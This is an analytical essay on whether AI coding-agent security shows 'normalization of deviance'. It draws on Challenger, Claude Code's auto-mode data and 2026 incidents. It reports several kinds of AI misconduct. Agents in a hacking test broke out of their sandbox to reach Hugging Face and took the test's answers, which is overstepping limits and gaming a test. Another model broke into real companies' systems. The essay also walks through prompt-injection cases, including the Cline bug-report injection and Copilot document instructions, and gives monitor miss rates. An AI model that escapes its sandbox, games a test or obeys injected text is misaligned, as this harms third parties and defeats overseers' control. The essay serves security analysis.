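The best candidates are two older rules of software security. One is that a program should treat anything from outside as possibly hostile and never let it act as a command. The other, least privilege, is that a program should have only the access it needs for its job. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out this rule in 1975. Both rules were standard teaching long before LLMs, and neither contains an exception for AI.

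The rule about outside input is hard to apply to an LLM. Programmers protected databases by sending commands and data separately, which an LLM does not allow. An assistant that summarizes web pages has to let those pages influence what it writes, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid the product. A vendor could fairly say that it built something the rule did not anticipate, rather than drifting from the rule. That would justify using a different protection, but not going without one.

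Least privilege has no such problem, because a company can restrict an agent's access without solving prompt injection. Microsoft has explicitly adopted the rule for agents. Under its principles, an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and a single permission covering six folders falls short of that. In this case, an outsider can hold the company to its own standard. But Microsoft published the principle and the looser preview at about the same time, so the gap reflects a product that had not yet met the standard and is not evidence that the standard eroded.

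Antigravity comes closer to Vaughan's pattern in one respect. Google released it with flaws that researchers had already described, and told at least one person who reported a flaw that the behavior was expected. Marshall's engineers similarly began to treat some erosion as normal. But Google also promised repairs and made some of them within months, and a single release is a much shorter record than five years of shuttle flights.

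### Why they carry on

Rehberger's last premise is that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He thinks they relax their guard or drop human oversight because it worked last time.

This premise has the least evidence. Vaughan had memos, review charts and sworn testimony that showed how engineers reasoned from one flight to the next. Rehberger works from outside the companies, using products and public statements, and some of those statements count against the premise. OpenAI wrote that it expects attackers to keep adapting, and it built its own attacker to find weaknesses before they do. It would have little reason to do that if it thought a year without incidents proved its product safe.

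Rehberger also blames competition and the rush to automate, which points to an explanation other than normalization of deviance. If executives know an agent can be hijacked and release it anyway because a rival would otherwise release one first, they are engaging in amoral calculation. The two explanations are partly compatible, since competition could affect a product team as production pressure affected NASA, leading its members to sincerely believe their safeguards are adequate. The public documents Rehberger cites are consistent with both explanations, but internal records could show which is right. Evidence that reviews became less strict after each quarter without an incident would support Rehberger, while a memo weighing expected lawsuits against market share would suggest amoral calculation.

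His argument that past success proves little is stronger. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 tasks without harm. If the tasks are independent and future ones resemble them, a standard calculation gives 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The same calculation for the shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger allows a failure rate of up to about 12 percent, so the flight record was weak evidence of safety even under these generous assumptions. With an agent, the assumption that the future will resemble the past fails as soon as someone attacks. No one chose a cold morning to make the shuttle's O-rings fail, but an attacker can try one text after another until something works, and can wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing.

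Failures are also harder to see. NASA recovered the boosters and could measure how much of the rubber O-rings had burned away, but a user whose agent has leaked a password may never find out. So a lack of known attacks is weaker evidence of safety than a lack of burned O-rings would have been.

The contrast with the O-ring has limits. Challenger launched in colder weather than any earlier flight, so past flights were a poor guide there too, even without an adversary. Defenders can also adapt. OpenAI sent a newly trained model to all Atlas users after its automated attacker found a new kind of attack, whereas NASA flew the same joint design for years after its engineers identified the weakness.

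Rehberger applies the term to an entire industry, while Vaughan studied a single chain of command. At NASA, the same offices reviewed each flight and cited their own earlier approvals. Microsoft, Google, Anthropic and Windsurf have no shared reviewer, and their defaults differ. A competitor's loose settings can still serve as a precedent, and customers who dislike approval prompts may move to products with fewer of them. An industry could become less careful in this way even if no company changed its mind about what was safe. Market pressure would be the cause, and Vaughan's account of how colleagues persuade one another would not explain it.

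Vaughan's account applies better inside one company. Rehberger guessed that Antigravity's release had caught Google's security team off guard. If he was right, the people who knew about the flaws were not the people who decided to ship, which is what she called structural secrecy.

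## What happened in 2026 and how it bears on the argument

Simon Willison recommended Rehberger's essay on his blog, in a review of the year and on a podcast, and admitted that it described his own habits. The review, *2025* (2025), says that he ran coding agents with automatic approval all the time, although he knew that a mistake could wipe his files and an injected instruction could steal his credentials. He wrote that an agent felt like "a completely different product" when it didn't keep stopping for confirmation. "It hasn't burned me yet," he wrote, and called that the problem.

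In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (January 2026), Simon Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. He conceded that every six months he had predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack, and each time it had failed to happen. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* (May 2026), he described a "disturbing realization" that his professional work with agents had started to converge with vibe coding, which means accepting AI-written code without reviewing it.

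In September, Willison wrote in *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026) that his prediction, by which he had meant hijacked coding agents causing real economic damage, "hasn't really played out". By November he was more optimistic. The notes to a podcast interview, Rachitsky's *Coding is solved—now what do we do?* (2026), list as a topic why he now thinks prompt injection may be solved, which he had thought impossible. He still takes precautions, and the day after recording the interview he released sandboxes for coding agents, mainly so that people could try models on their own computers without worrying about a mistake or an injection.

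The absence of a disaster in 2026 is some evidence against Willison's forecast, but it hardly tests Rehberger's argument. Normalization happens in years without a disaster, so Rehberger would expect a year like 2026, as would anyone who thought the products had become safe. How companies handled their safeguards during that time is better evidence, and the best-documented case is a change Anthropic made to Claude Code.

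### A new default in Claude Code

In March 2026, Anthropic introduced an optional "auto mode" for Claude Code. Until then the default was manual approval, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called "a safe default". In auto mode, a second model screens each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

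On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. This looks like what Rehberger warned about, a company removing human oversight because nothing had gone wrong, but Anthropic argues in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the oversight had already stopped working. Users approved 97 percent of permission prompts, though they were willing to refuse Claude in other cases, rejecting 39 percent of the plans it presented. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

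Anthropic also hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

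Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode let through. Another 110 got past both. If testers had also reviewed every command that auto mode let through, the number caught would have risen from 937 to 943. Developers guarding their own code might be more careful than paid testers in an artificial environment, where a bad decision had no consequences for them. But they would have to be far more careful to close this gap.

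Results from real use support the same conclusion, though less firmly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Auto mode was still optional then, so the people who chose it may have been doing different work.

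Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve one action after another. He was more worried about attackers than about accidents, and he wanted independent confirmation that the screen could stop attacks. He doubted, for example, that any screen could catch a software package with instructions for the agent to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests. He wrote that he would "dearly like to be proved wrong" about his prediction.

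### What zero successes prove

Anthropic's strongest evidence on attackers comes from tests it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, an outside company. Trajectory Labs built 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times. A successful attack would have led to harm such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with a comparable automatic reviewer, 42 of 720 attempts succeeded (5.83 percent).

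The calculation that bounds an agent's failure rate after 10,000 harmless tasks also applies here. If attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 percent. It is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4 percent.

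But the ten runs of each scenario repeat the same attack, and a model that resists a planted email once will probably resist it again. If only the 72 scenarios are independent, the bound is 3/72, so the success rate on new scenarios of the same kind could be as high as about 4 percent. Even at the lower figure of 0.4 percent, an attack could be profitable, because a text that reached 1,000 agents would hijack about four of them.

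Neither figure is an upper limit on how well a better attacker could do. The attacks in the test had been optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Trajectory Labs then tried them on newer ones. Those 72 scenarios are not a random sample of what an attacker who adapts to the current model would try. The AI safety company Apollo Research tested the screen more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The screen missed 12 percent of them at first and 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that 7 percent is not the miss rate in ordinary use.

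The injection test also shows little about how well the screen works, because the models resisted nearly every attack on their own and left the screen almost nothing to catch. With the permission checks off and no screen, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09 percent of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. This resistance is an improvement on the refusals that Rehberger got past in 2025, but by his standard it is still not a security boundary.

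A public challenge produced a similar result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his AI assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and trick it into leaking a secret. Willison reported in June that about 2,000 people had made some 6,000 attempts and all had failed. The upper bound on the success rate is 0.05 percent if every email counts as an independent attempt and 0.15 percent if every person does. It would be higher still if many people tried the same tricks. Irarrázaval had also told the assistant never to reveal credentials, run commands or send data elsewhere because of an email, and an assistant whose job is to act on email would need looser rules.

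Willison thought the result matched his impression that training had made these attacks much harder. He still advised against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage. Research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Willison summarized the same month, supports that caution. Developers mark which text comes from the user and which is the model's own reasoning, but the models they studied relied more on a passage's style than on the marks. Attack text that imitated a model's reasoning worked 61 percent of the time on average. Rewording it in a different style, with the same meaning, cut the success rate to 10 percent. The researchers expect defense to remain a game of "whack-a-mole" until models can reliably identify the source of a piece of text.

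### Attacks that got through

The incident closest to Willison's prediction hit Cline, which makes a coding agent, early in the year. Cline used Claude Code to sort incoming bug reports and let it run commands, although anyone could file a report. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that an instruction in a report's title could make the agent install a malicious package. The sorting agent had no access to the keys for publishing new versions of Cline, but it shared a store of saved files with the release process, which did. The package could leave altered files there, and the release process would load them and expose the keys.

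Khan reported this privately. According to Willison, Cline did not act on the report promptly, and an anonymous attacker published a tampered version of the product. The tampered version installed OpenClaw, an AI assistant, on users' machines and did nothing worse. The attacker could have chosen a far more harmful program, so Cline's defenses did little to limit the damage. Still, acting slowly on one report differs from repeatedly reviewing a flaw and accepting it, as happened with the O-rings.

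Microsoft's Copilot for Word is a closer example of a product that stays in use with a known flaw. Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a document could make Copilot alter the text a user was drafting and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could infect others. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before he published in July, but it had no fix for the whole class of attack, which did not surprise Willison. An incomplete fix may mean that Microsoft had come to tolerate the flaw, or that nobody knows how to remove it without removing the feature.

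Attackers also took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot to link the accounts to a new email address. Willison thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection, since nobody had hidden anything. The attack still supports Rehberger's case for downstream controls, because checking that the person asking owned the account would have stopped it.

In October, the security company Forever Security found a file planted in a customer's Downloads folder that told a coding agent to install a known malicious package (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). The company stopped the agent before any code ran but could not determine how the file had got there. In the company's tests, similar files hijacked Codex and Claude Code. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) also describes a tampered Claude Code extension that was available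 for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. This was a supply-chain attack, in which someone corrupts software before users install it, and it did not depend on hijacking a model with text. In August, Rehberger reported finding a way past Claude Code's new default.

These cases show that real attackers had begun to use injection, but not that such attacks became more common, because nobody involved counted them from month to month. Many of the year's other reports came from researchers, and companies often fixed the flaws these researchers found. The email company Superhuman, for example, treated a flaw that leaked users' messages as a high-priority incident.

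In June, OpenAI went beyond individual repairs and released Lockdown Mode, which limits the network requests that ChatGPT can make, so that a hijacked session has fewer ways to send data out. The limits do not rely on a model's judgment, so they are the sort of control Rehberger had asked for. But the mode is optional, and OpenAI's security chief said it was "not meant for everyone". Willison inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not robustly protect people against a determined attacker.

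### Agents that nobody hijacked

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). The attack did not involve prompt injection. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that ask an agent to turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and put them in a sandbox that could reach only an internal service for installing software. Willison reports that the agents found an unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and took the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database.

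The agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them by means it had not intended, and no attacker had planted an instruction. The incident therefore neither fulfills Willison's prediction nor supports Rehberger's account of injection. It does complicate Rehberger's remedy of sandboxing, because a sandbox is also software and a capable enough agent may find a flaw in it.

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21. From July 25 to 28, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own cyberattack tests with agents it had deliberately given internet access. In 122 attempts, it found 19 instances of agents taking unsanctioned action online, some against real people and organizations. None of the attacks succeeded. Willison was surprised that the institute had not restricted the agents' network access at all.

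Google's handling of a similar incident fits Vaughan's pattern more closely. During a test in May, its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems. Google knew by July but disclosed the break-ins only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. According to Willison, Google explained that the model had caused no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real. NASA's managers reasoned similarly when a damaged O-ring had held. But Google was explaining why it had not disclosed the incident, which does not show that it continued testing in the same way.

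### Learning or normalization?

Barkett and colleagues, writing in September 2026, apply Vaughan's concept to the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. They add two later elements to production pressure and structural secrecy: false assurance from past success and the erosion of independent oversight. They illustrate the erosion of oversight with Boeing's 737 MAX, whose safety certification was largely carried out by Boeing's own employees on the regulator's behalf. AI laboratories likewise write, run and enforce most of the safety policies meant to restrain them.

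Some of their evidence fits the concept poorly. They cite the Hugging Face incident as an example of false assurance, but it shows only that a sandbox failed, not that earlier successes had led OpenAI to relax it. They also argue that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. That may well be true of AI, but then, as with Luu's startups, there is no earlier standard to drift from.

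They acknowledge that the full evidence for normalization appears only after a disaster, and that what is visible now is equally consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They also accept that AI faults are harder to measure, and that AI developers discuss these risks far more openly than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, but they argue that awareness alone will not prevent drift.

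Barkett and colleagues' most useful contribution is a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing risk. A learning company's safety policies should change when new safety information arrives, while those of a company normalizing risk should change with competitive events, such as a rival's release, and become more permissive over time. They propose testing this on each revision of the laboratories' published policies but have not yet done so.

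Claude Code's default is a good test of the argument because Anthropic had put the earlier standard in writing. The August change came with a good deal of new safety information, including unfavorable results such as the 11 percent of dangerous commands that auto mode let through. The data also gave a reason to drop the old check, which was failing most of the time. NASA had no comparable evidence that accepting a burned O-ring was safer than requiring an undamaged one.

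Other details fit normalization better. Anthropic's stated question was whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". That is a much lower standard than the attentive reviewer the prompts were designed for, and it had dropped because users had stopped paying attention. Anthropic's staff had also adopted auto mode before the public saw any evaluation results. In an early July interview included in Willison's newsletter, Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team said he no longer remembered approving actions by hand, and remarked on "how much amnesia we have". His colleague Cat Wu told Willison that almost everyone at Anthropic used auto mode and that the evaluations would follow in the coming weeks. The company may already have had the results.

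There were also commercial reasons. Anthropic reported that business customers using auto mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes, and that the new default made its latest model, Claude Opus 5, more practical for tasks lasting hours. OpenAI already offered automatic review in Codex. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too. It said that the published data was specifically for Claude Code and that it had used the findings to strengthen auto mode everywhere, but it was still relying on a case made for Claude Code to change the default in other products.

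The August decision looks more like learning, and the October one is harder to classify. Neither is conclusive, because the safety data and the commercial incentive favored the same choice. A better test would come if the two favored different choices, for instance if a serious attack got through auto mode while competitors kept their own automatic defaults. Anthropic would then restore some of the checks even if customers complained, if it were learning, or find a reason to keep the default, if it were normalizing deviance.
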